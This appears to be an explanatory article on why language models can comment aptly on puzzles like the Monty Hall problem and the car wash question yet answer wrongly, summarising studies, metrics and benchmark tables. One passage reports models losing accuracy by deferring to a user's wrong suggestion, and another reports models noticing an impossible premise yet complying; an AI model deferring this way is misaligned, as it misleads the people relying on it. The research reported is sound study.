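# Whether language models can explain why a puzzle is interesting and still get its answer wrong

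## The gap between commentary and answer

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Given a puzzle, a model usually writes a solution along with *commentary* on what sort of puzzle it is, why people find it interesting, and where they tend to go wrong. The *answer* is the model's final solution, which someone can mark right or wrong. A model can write perceptive commentary and still give a wrong answer, or point out a mistake in its working and continue without correcting it. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied such mismatches under several names, some of which overlap in meaning while others only sound related.

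### An example with glass doors

The following example, which no particular model produced, starts from the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle. A contestant picks one of three closed doors. Behind one is a car, and behind the others are goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens an unpicked door with a goat behind it, then offers to let the contestant switch to the other closed door. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is right one time in three and the host's move does not change that. Most people think switching makes no difference, according to Scientific American's *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong*. *Modeling the Monty Hall Decision Problem with Reaction Kinetics* (2025) gives a version with a million doors, of which the host opens 999,998, making the advantage of switching obvious.

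In a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors, the contestant can see the car and has already picked the door in front of it. The host opens another door, where a goat was already visible, and offers the chance to switch. A model replies that this is a wonderful problem because its probabilities are so counterintuitive, then advises the contestant to switch, which would lose the car.

How much a wrong answer conflicts with the praise before it depends on the content of that praise. "A classic that shows how poor our intuitions about chance are" is generic. It would suit many other puzzles, and a model could write it from the general look of the question, so a wrong answer after it is not inconsistent with it.

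Suppose instead that the model had written, "The host's knowledge is what makes switching win two times in three." That is a good remark about the famous version of the puzzle, but it is false about this version. The remark is fully consistent with the model's advice, but both belong to a different problem.

Or suppose the model had written, "The doors are glass, so the contestant can see the car and there is nothing left to estimate." This remark identifies the feature that decides the case. If the model then answers "switch," it contradicts its own premise. There is a gap in the strict sense only when a model identifies the deciding feature and still gives a wrong answer. Much of the impression that models "understand" problems they then fail probably comes from generic praise and from remarks that fit only the famous version.

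For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles slightly so that the answers became obvious. Four people then read the models' solutions and marked any that borrowed wrong or superfluous material from the original puzzle. They found it in 80 of 97 solutions by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and in 38 of 97 by OpenAI's o1, both since replaced. Six of those 38 solutions by o1 still ended in the right answer. One was for a puzzle about chameleons in three colours. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The edited puzzle starts with 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and asks whether they can all become one colour. They can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. o1 said yes, but it adapted the proof that the original puzzle is impossible, found that the proof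 no longer ruled the outcome out, and never showed how to reach it. A right answer can therefore also come with poor commentary, which a test that scores only answers will miss.

A strict gap also occurs outside constructed examples. The Financial Times column *AI has all the answers. Even the wrong ones* describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o, then new, on a Monty Hall problem with four doors, two of which the host opens, and a prize of $10,000. The model had to decide whether it was worth paying $3,500 to switch. It is, because switching raises the chance of winning from 25 to 75 percent, which is worth $5,000 on average. The model explained each step clearly and avoided the usual trap, but then added a nonsensical assumption and reached the wrong conclusion. In the glass-door puzzle, almost nothing remains to be worked out once someone has mentioned the glass. Here some arithmetic remained,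 and a slip in it is less surprising than a flat contradiction. The more work remains after a problem's deciding feature has been identified, the less a wrong answer shows about whether the model used that feature.

### How a model writes a reply

A model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network processes all the text so far, meaning the question and whatever the model has already written, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats. For a question $q$ and a reply of $K$ tokens, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

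$$P(t_1,\dots,t_K \mid q)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(t_k \mid q,\,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

In *greedy decoding*, the program always takes the most likely token. In *sampling*, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different replies.

Text in a reply can therefore influence only the text that comes after it, and nothing in the procedure checks that the later text follows from the earlier text. Models have learned to write conclusions that fit the preceding sentences, and their conclusions usually do. But they have also learned other tendencies, such as writing "switch" after a story about a host, three doors and a goat, as many articles do.

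Many models also write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, in which they work on the problem before giving an answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, got older models to do this by putting a few worked examples before the question. They treated each output as a pair, a reasoning path $r$ and an answer $a$. For arithmetic problems, a small program took the first number after the words "The answer is" and ignored everything else, so a flawless derivation and complete nonsense would get the same mark if the same number followed.

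More recent reasoning models write long traces unprompted, and users may see little or nothing of them. Malek and colleagues had to leave o3 and DeepSeek's R1 out of their count of borrowed material because these models often returned only a final answer. A trace is defined by its place in the process and commentary by its subject, so the remark about the glass could appear in the trace, the visible reply or both. A trace can also have its own failures, such as "answer thrashing", where it alternates between the answer the model has worked out and another one.

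### The order of commentary and answer

Since earlier text can shape later text, the order in which a test asks for commentary and answer affects what its result means.

When the commentary comes first, it is part of the model's input when the model writes its answer. A remark that names the deciding feature may then help, much as a reasoning trace does, and a remark borrowed from the famous version of the puzzle may do harm. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight recent models, each with and without a reasoning trace, 20 counterintuitive probability problems and added a wrong suggestion to the prompt. A bare wrong answer lowered accuracy by 11 percent on average, relative to the same problems without a suggestion. A wrong answer with a fallacious justification that the researchers had invented lowered it by 7 percent, and one with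 a justification that another model had written lowered it by 34 percent. The prompt presented all of these as the user's own opinion, so some of the loss may be deference to the user. Still, the results show that a fluent, misguided paragraph can make the answer that follows it less accurate. A correct commentary followed by a wrong answer is the hardest case to explain away, because the model had the relevant sentence in its input when it answered.

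When the answer comes first, the commentary can no longer affect it. After writing "switch", a model may produce whatever remarks make "switch" look sensible, so commentary that supports the answer is weak evidence. Commentary that undercuts the answer is stronger evidence because the model wrote it despite the influence of its earlier text.

The third possibility is to ask for the commentary and the answer in *separate conversations*, so that neither can influence the other. This is the cleanest way to find out whether a model can produce both, but chance variation between conversations can look like a gap. Suppose that on some puzzle a model names the deciding feature in 80 percent of the commentary conversations and answers correctly in 70 percent of the others. If we pair the conversations at random, $0.8 \times 0.3 = 24$ percent of the pairs will combine good commentary with a wrong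 answer, although no single conversation contains a contradiction. One sample of each therefore proves little, and a researcher needs repeated samples. The convincing result is a puzzle on which the commentary is nearly always right and the answer nearly always wrong.

When a model uses a hidden reasoning trace, the order of its reply may not match the order in which it produced the commentary and the answer. The model may settle on its answer in the trace and only then write a reply that opens with commentary.

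### Monitoring and control

It is tempting to say that the model in the glass-door example "noticed" the glass and failed to act on it. Psychology has a vocabulary for this, which comes from research on how people judge their own memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. Information flows between them in two directions. In *monitoring*, the object level informs the meta-level, for example that an answer feels shaky. In *control*, the meta-level changes what the object level does: start, continue, stop, try another way. They compared the two to listening and speaking on a telephone. (Control in this sense has nothing to do with people keeping control of AI systems.)

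Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Control alone provides no information, so a system could keep changing course without detecting whether it had gone wrong. Nelson and Narens also describe the opposite case, a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. Brain imaging gives some support for the separation in people. In *The neural system of metacognition accompanying decision-making in the prefrontal cortex*, Qiu, Su and colleagues (2018) had volunteers solve small Sudoku problems or judge the direction of moving dots, rate their confidence, and then decide again on the same item. Activity in one frontal region correlated with uncertainty about the first decision, while activity in another correlated with how much the second decision reduced that uncertainty.

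Behaviour alone often cannot tell which of the two has failed. Nelson and Narens describe students who had instructions to study each item until they were sure of recalling it, and who then recalled 49 percent. Perhaps they misjudged what they had learned, or perhaps they judged it well enough and stopped anyway. The same ambiguity affects work on language models. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, put 524 questions to 20 models and, on most of them, asked after each answer whether the model wanted to keep it or withdraw it. The main measure is the difference

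$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{incorrect}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{correct}).$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 39 percentage points, meaning it withdrew wrong answers much more often than right ones. Five models, four of them Google's Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli calls that pattern consistent with monitoring without control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring, because a model that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would also keep both at the same rate. To show monitoring without control, an experiment needs a separate signal that tracks the errors, such as the model saying its answer is probably wrong, even though it keeps the answer.

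By that requirement, a model that sees the doors are glass is monitoring, in Nelson and Narens's sense, only if it applies the fact to its own answer, as in "My advice to switch must be wrong, since the doors are glass." "The doors are glass" is just a remark about the problem, so a strict gap between commentary and answer can exist without any monitoring. Writing on language models often blurs this distinction. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no clear shared definition of metacognition, the umbrella term for monitoring and control, and many papers that use it for any case of a model reviewing and revising its output.

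### Three meanings of "self-consistency"

A natural name for what the glass-door reply lacks is self-consistency. Unfortunately the term already has at least three uses.

Wang and colleagues choose an answer by *self-consistency voting*, which means sampling many replies to one question and taking the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, this raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The vote counts only final answers, so a reply that mentions the glass counts the same as one that does not if both end in "switch". Even a unanimous answer can be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a class of errors in which the greedy answer and 15 further samples all have the same meaning and are all wrong.

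Other researchers use "self-consistency" to mean that a model's answers to different questions do not contradict one another. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) calls this logical consistency and notes that some papers call it self-consistency. *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the field has no agreed definition of consistency. One definition it describes requires a model to give the same answer to two questions with the same meaning. A plainer name is *agreement across answers*. A model would lack it if it said in one conversation that the contestant is certain to win by staying, and in another that the contestant should switch.

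More recently, the term has also covered agreement between what a model explains and what it does. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how often a model applies a concept the same way when generating something as when evaluating it. *Position* (2026) also includes the match between a model's behaviour and its own descriptions of that behaviour. For example, a model's explanation and behaviour disagree when it defines a rhyme scheme correctly and then writes a line that does not rhyme.

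This last meaning is closest to the gap between commentary and answer, but even this kind of consistency doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The model that explains why the host's knowledge favours switching, and then advises switching, is consistent in all three senses if it does so every time, but its advice still loses the car.

### Looking inside the network

The discussion so far covers only the text that a model writes. Researchers can also examine the model's *internal activity*, the numbers the network computes while producing that text. Three of their tools need a short explanation.

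A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from this activity. They might collect the activity for many puzzles, some where the contestant can see the prize and some where the contestant can't, and test whether a probe can tell the two sets apart. If it can, the information is present in the activity, but the model may not use it when it answers.

An *internal feature* is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with something recognisable in the text, such as glass or game shows. An *attribution graph* maps which features strengthened or weaken​ed which others as the model predicted the next token for one prompt. Researchers usually build the graph from a simplified copy of the network. For the glass doors, the graph might show a strong path to the word "switch" from the features for the famous puzzle, and only a weak one from the features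 for glass.

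## Puzzles: what models say about them and whether they solve them

The model in the glass-door example called the problem wonderful, but anyone can write that about any puzzle. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared models' and people's ideas of an interesting mathematics problem by having both rate the same problems.

### How interesting people and models find a problem

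Their first raters were 63 people with some college mathematics, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Each person saw ten problems, mostly from American school competitions or close variants of them. They thought about each problem for at least a minute, rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100, and wrote a short explanation. The researchers excluded anyone who rated one of the items, "What is 28 + 13?", above 90 for interest. Another 48 raters were contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They rated past Olympiad problems and said how much they value various qualities in a problem, such as a simple and elegant statement.

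Twelve language models then rated the same problems, usually 20 times each, so that their ratings could vary as the human ratings did. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small model, to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

The models' average ratings were close to the human averages, with a squared correlation $R^2$ of 0.48 to 0.78 on the competition problems (1 would be a perfect match). Two random halves of the human group had an $R^2$ of 0.72 with each other, so the best models agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another. However, there were only 18 problems, and some of the agreement was probably easy to reach because it takes little judgment to rank a competition problem above 28 + 13.

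Individual ratings matched less well. People disagree about what is interesting, while most models gave a narrower or shifted range of scores. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how many points the ratings in one set would have to move, on average, to reproduce the other. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B was 12.4 points from the human ratings, GPT-5 was 21.2 and o3 was 21.9. Pooling o3 with three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1. Most models also varied less than people in their reasons. When asked 50 times how much a given quality matters, they used only one or two of the four levels, while the Olympiad contestants used all of them.

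The average $R^2$ between a rater's interest scores and the same rater's difficulty scores was 0.47 for people and 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models. A reasoning model's interest score therefore adds little information beyond how hard the problem looks to it. By that standard, a model should rate the glass-door puzzle as uninteresting, because there is nothing to work out. If it praises the puzzle anyway, it is probably rating the famous version instead.

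The researchers also had three of the models write competition problems, 90 in all, and removed the invalid ones by hand. Thirty new participants, who did not know where the problems came from, rated how interesting they were. The average ratings were 59 for Mistral 7B's problems, 62 for o3's and 63 for those by Qwen 235B Thinking, a much larger model than Mistral 7B. The differences were not significant. The hand filtering matters because a problem with contradictory conditions can seem as interesting as a sound one. Models were also worse at predicting what people would think of these problems. The best model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ratings, which could be due to chance.

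Mishra and colleagues did not report whether the models could solve the problems they rated, and no study that measures both has turned up. Small Mistral models had the most humanlike spread of ratings, while o3, which is far stronger at mathematics, had the least. This is only weak, indirect evidence about how the two abilities relate, because a judge with good and very steady taste would also score badly on spread.

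### The missing measurement

Suppose someone ran that study on 100 puzzles, and a model commented well on 90 and solved 60. If the quality of its commentary were unrelated to whether it solved the puzzle, we would expect 90 percent of its 40 wrong answers, or 36, to come with good commentary.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good commentary | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Poor commentary | 6 | 4 | 10 |
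| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If a model comments well on 90 of 100 puzzles and answers 40 wrong, we would expect 36 of the wrong answers to come with good commentary if the two were unrelated. Thirty-six such examples, however impressive, would therefore not show a link between commentary and answers. Only 10 puzzles have poor commentary, so even with the strongest possible link, at least 30 of the 40 wrong answers must come with good commentary. Within the possible range of 30 to 40, a count well below 36 would mean that good commentary tends to go with right answers, and a count above 36 would mean that it tends to go with wrong ones.

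A count of 31 still wouldn't show that good commentary helps a model solve puzzles. Easy puzzles tend to get both good commentary and right answers, and hard puzzles tend to get neither, so differences in difficulty are enough to lower the count. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare puzzles of similar difficulty, or many attempts at the same puzzle.

The table also depends on how strictly the marker judges the commentary. For the glass-door puzzle, a lenient marker would accept a remark that is true only of the famous version, but a strict one would reject it. The two markers would agree on most puzzles but often disagree on altered ones.

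### Famous puzzles with a detail changed

Malek and colleagues edited 97 puzzles to make them trivial, the largest such set considered here. They looked for material borrowed from the originals and also scored the answers. Every model did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. The gap ranged from 13 percentage points for o3 to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which solved 79 percent of the originals and 18 percent of the trivial versions.

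A low score on the altered puzzles could mean that a model recalled the famous solution, or that it couldn't handle the simple logic. To find out which, the researchers took 64 of the puzzles with short answers and retold each one with a new setting and wording but the same logic. The retold chameleon puzzle has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. As with the chameleons, the two equal groups can pair off. If a model fails the chameleon version but solves the football version, the logic didn't cause the failure.

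| Model | Original (97 puzzles) | Altered (97) | Altered (subset of 64) | Altered and retold (same 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 53% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
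| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better on the retold versions, so resemblance to a famous puzzle seems to lower accuracy. The size of the effect is less certain. For o3 the difference is 5 points, or about three puzzles out of 64. o1 still missed 41 percent of the retold puzzles, which resemble the originals much less, so recall of the originals can't fully explain its mistakes.

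Recall would explain why apt commentary so often accompanies a wrong answer. On the internet, a famous puzzle usually comes with its solution and a paragraph about why people get it wrong. A prompt that looks like the puzzle makes both of these likely continuations. On this account, the model recalls the commentary and the answer together, and both are wrong about the new puzzle because they belong to the original. Human markers found that 22 of o1's 97 solutions, and 40 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, had a wrong answer and were almost identical to the original puzzle's solution. The lenient marker could put many of these in the "good commentary, wrong answer" cell, while the strict one would put them under poor commentary.

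These experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about recall but little about the strict gap, where a model identifies the deciding feature and still answers wrongly. They also tested old models, all from 2024 and early 2025, and the newer ones in the table generally did better.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question with no famous solution spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a test by the software company Opper, put the question to each model ten times. Five models answered correctly all ten times, and 33 never did.

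The comments in some of the wrong replies vary widely in how specific they are. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, reproduce a reply that called the question "trickier than it sounds" and then recommended walking, allowing that someone with mobility problems might drive. That praise is generic, though true. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that driving would make sense only if the car had to go into an automatic wash, but it treated this deciding consideration as an unlikely exception and chose walking.

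Why would a model mention the consideration and not follow it? Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, have the most informative experiment on this. They took seven open-weight models, whose internal probabilities anyone can read off, and measured how strongly each one leaned towards "walk" as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres:

$$s(d)=\log P(\text{walk}\mid d)-\log P(\text{drive}\mid d)$$

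For a trip to a coffee shop, $s$ should fall with distance, since people walk to a near one and drive to a far one. For the car wash, distance is irrelevant. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would favour driving at every distance. In fact the car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve in all seven models, only lower:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta,$$

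with $\delta$ between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. The need for the car counted for something, but as a weight on the scales against the short distance. In six models the distance won at close range, and they switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, said drive at 50 metres and everywhere else. Its curve sloped in the same way, but it had little inclination to walk even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

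This fits the Sonnet reply well. A model can state a consideration that only makes an answer more likely, and still give a different answer. Li and colleagues say they measured behaviour, not the computation behind it, and Sonnet was not among the seven models.

### When a model names the reason

A small experiment by an independent researcher comes closest here to filling in the missing table. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Jo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered "drive" when given only the question, but did so in 85 percent of trials when instructed to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order. Those instructions push the model to state the goal before it answers. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered "drive" and named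 the reason in all 100 trials.

Jo then placed the instructions inside the much longer prompt of a job-interview coaching program, which also told the model to lead with specifics. With one user profile in the prompt, the model never said drive in 20 trials. With another profile it said drive six times. For that second profile, Jo's totals give this table:

| | Said drive | Did not say drive | Total |
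|---|---|---|---|
| Named the reason | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Did not name it | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

In five trials, the model named the reason but did not say "drive", close to the $7\times 14/20=4.9$ we would expect if naming the reason were unrelated to the answer. Across these 20 trials, knowing that the model had mentioned the reason would not have helped predict its answer.

Twenty trials of one question are weak evidence, and Jo scored them by searching for set phrases, so some replies may be in the wrong cell of the table. Such a table can also mislead when it combines different prompts. If we add the 20 trials with the first profile and the first 20 with the short prompt, the expected number across all 60 is 15.3 and the actual number is still five, which looks like a strong link between naming the reason and answering correctly. But most of that link comes from differences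 between the prompts, the same problem that easy and hard puzzles cause. Every reply to the short prompt gave both the reason and the right answer, and no reply to the long prompt with the first profile gave either.

The long prompt probably caused errors by leading the model to answer before it reasoned. In a separate trial with similar instructions, the model opened with the wrong answer, "Short answer: Walk", then went through the four steps, observed that the car has to be there, and finished by correctly recommending driving.

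Wu and colleagues looked for the same thing on a larger scale. They wrote 1,145 everyday requests that rest on something impossible and surrounded it with prices, distances and times. One type of request involves filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and another involves carrying water in a slotted spoon. A separate model sorted the replies of 12 models by whether they spotted the problem early, late or never, and whether they went along with the request.

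Among replies that noted the problem early, the share that went ahead with the plan or calculation anyway ranged from 20 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for MiniMax-M2.7. (Wu and colleagues report 86 percent for GLM-5.1, but their index excludes replies that noted the problem and stopped. Including those lowers the rate to 62 percent.) These rates are high for fairly recent models, but the researchers built the set by keeping requests that strong models had failed, so the rates are little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Some of the replies may not be inconsistent. Stating that a plan can't work and then supplying the costs the user asked for is unhelpful, or perhaps too obliging, but it isn't a contradiction.

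Their follow-up is easier to interpret. They took the cases where four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the fact alone in a new conversation. Each model answered more than 90 percent of these questions correctly. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about car-wash questions, that models have the knowledge they need but fail to use it in their answers.

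### Would it help to call it a brainteaser?

If models fail because they mistake the car wash question for a request for ordinary travel advice, warning them that it is a brainteaser might be enough. I found no controlled test of such a warning. The forum thread *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, started by felix089, contains a single anecdote about two models, in which a user added the words "Hint: trick question". A version of Grok 4.1 that had failed all ten of Wunderlich's trials then answered "drive", while Claude Haiku still answered "walk".

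Wu and colleagues tested several prompts on two models. One warned that the request might rest on an impossible premise, and others told the model to check first whether the task was feasible. All of them raised the scores substantially. But every request in the set was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly.

Li and colleagues ran the check that this needs. They wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, and the action that human raters prefer changes with it. A model does well only if its answer changes too. Their measure, selectivity, is

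$$S=P(\text{cautious action}\mid\text{constraint present})-P(\text{cautious action}\mid\text{constraint absent}),$$

where the cautious action is the one that the constraint would require, such as driving. A model that always chose it would be right whenever the constraint applied and would score zero. Telling models to list the conditions necessary for the goal, which amounts to asking for commentary before the answer, did not reliably improve selectivity in any of the four models tested. For GPT-5.4 it left the scores almost unchanged where the constraint was present and made the model more likely to apply a constraint that was absent. Of 12 combinations of prompt and model, one gave a statistically reliable gain, and it was small.

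Jo's jump from 0 to 85 percent is therefore uncertain evidence of better reasoning. Jo never asked a version in which walking was right, so the instructions may have helped the model take the car into account or may only have made it more likely to answer "drive". Sonnet 4.6 gave the reason in all 100 trials, which supports the first explanation, but the evidence would be stronger if Jo had also asked about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card.

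### How many people get it wrong?

Researchers who write these tests often say that no person would fail the questions. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) writes that every human immediately sees the answer to a similar question, about returning a rental car across the street, but concedes that there is no formal human baseline. Eight models averaged 40 percent on the five of the test's 100 brainteasers that are most like the car wash question.

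Wunderlich collected a human baseline for the car wash question. A data company showed the question to 10,000 people with two answer buttons, and 71.5 percent correctly chose drive. GPT-5 did about as well, getting seven out of ten right, and most of the models in the test did worse.

Commenters in the forum thread objected that the survey did not screen out people who press any button to get past the question. Such people could account for some of the errors, but if they chose at random, they would have to make up 57 percent of the participants to account for all of them. Others said the question is odd and a sensible person would ask where the car is. Offering a choice between walking and driving also suggests that both are possible, which may mislead people in the same way it misleads models.

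People do much better when they take more care. The raters in Li and colleagues' study, who had training and written instructions, chose the cautious action in 96.5 percent of their ratings when the constraint was present and in 9.8 percent when it was absent. These figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed. This baseline shows what people can do when they pay attention, whereas the earlier one shows what they do with a few seconds and no stake in the result. Supporting a claim that models lack an understanding that people have requires the attentive baseline, along with people's commentary on the puzzles. Neither study scored that commentary, so nobody knows how often a person remarks that the car must be there and then says to walk.

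### Right answers with the wrong reasons

The opposite mismatch, a right answer with a bad explanation, is at least as common in these studies, and tests that count only right answers score it as a success. On Wunderlich's first try, Perplexity's Sonar got the car wash question right by arguing that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less than walking. In the ten repeat trials it made the same argument each time but concluded that the user should walk, so the argument can hardly have been the reason for the answer.

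Li and colleagues' pairs show how widespread the milder form is. Their results for five of the ten models were:

| | Cautious action, constraint present | Cautious action, constraint absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
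| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint and would rank first on the first column alone. But in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the cautious action in both versions, so its right answers there did not depend on the fact that made them right. The models also still failed most often where something has to be physically present, as at the car wash. On these constraints, the ten models together chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent or more on other kinds, and GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47 percent of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models on average chose driving less than half the time.

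Li and colleagues tested the models as they stood in July 2026, and the newest models in Wu and colleagues' study, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, came out earlier that year. No controlled results for the models of late 2026 have been found. Those models may well answer "drive", but the original question would no longer be a good way to find out why, because it has become famous and many web pages explain what makes it hard. One participant in the forum thread had already posted a reply in which Google's search assistant explained at length why most models fail the question and then answered it correctly, quite possibly because it was summarising pages about it. The gift-card version, where the answer is to walk, is now in effect an altered version of a well-known puzzle.

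## Experiments that compare explaining a concept with using it

Most puzzle tests score only the answer. When a model recommends walking to the car wash, its answer doesn't show whether it lacked the relevant idea or had it and didn't use it. A more direct test asks the model to explain something, checks the explanation, and then sets a task that needs the same knowledge. The best-known study of this kind is *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses *potemkin* to mean a mistake about a concept that the model appears to understand. The term comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

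### A broken rhyme

In the opening example of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, the researchers asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly replied that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ends in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost", so the missing word has to rhyme with "out", as "about" does. GPT-4o filled in "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

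It is hard to imagine a person giving these three replies in a row. "Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", so perhaps the model matched it to the neighbouring lines instead of the right one, but one example isn't enough to tell.

The last reply is limited evidence that GPT-4o can notice a mistake, because the researchers' question named the two words that should have rhymed. GPT-4o only had to compare their sounds, so the reply doesn't show whether it would have found the mismatch by rereading its own poem.

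### Why exams work for people

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume the pupil can also recognise one. Mancoridis and colleagues formally define when that assumption is justified.

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ that marks each text as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct one. People hold only some of the conceivable interpretations, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of those they do hold. A *keystone set* $S$ is a minimal set of texts for which

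$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

Anyone who misunderstands the concept will get at least one question in the keystone set wrong. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it that way and write haikus with the same mistake. A short exam can test a large concept because people misunderstand it in only a few, regular ways.

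A language model might misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't. It has *potemkin understanding* if it gets everything in $S$ right but $f\neq f^*$, and each text on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ is a potemkin. Exams written for people are valid for models when $\mathcal{F}_l$, the set of interpretations that models can have, equals $\mathcal{F}_h$, though it is enough that every model misunderstanding is one that people also have. One potemkin shows that $\mathcal{F}_l\neq\mathcal{F}_h$ and that even the weaker condition fails.

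The framework does not distinguish slips from misunderstandings. Under its formal definition, a poet who knows the rules of haiku but miscounts the syllables once has the wrong interpretation of the concept. Some slips are inevitable when a model's answers are sampled, so a single failure after a good definition could be a slip. The argument therefore depends on how often the failures happen and on whether people who know the concept make them too.

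### Thirty-two concepts and three tasks

The researchers chose 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each one, and the researchers judged 211 of the 224 definitions (94.2 percent) correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways.

In *classification*, a model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. The literary examples included entries from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether a post showed a given bias, and the majority judgment was used as the correct answer.

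In *generation*, a model wrote its own instance of the concept under extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In *editing*, the model changed an example to make it either fit the concept or no longer fit it, for instance by filling in the hidden part of a haiku.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. For classification, where guessing gives 50 percent, the researchers doubled the share so that guessing would score 1. They did not double the other two. The published classification rates therefore need halving before anyone compares them with the rest:

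| Model | Classification, published rate | Classification, wrong answers | Generation, wrong answers | Editing, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
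| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

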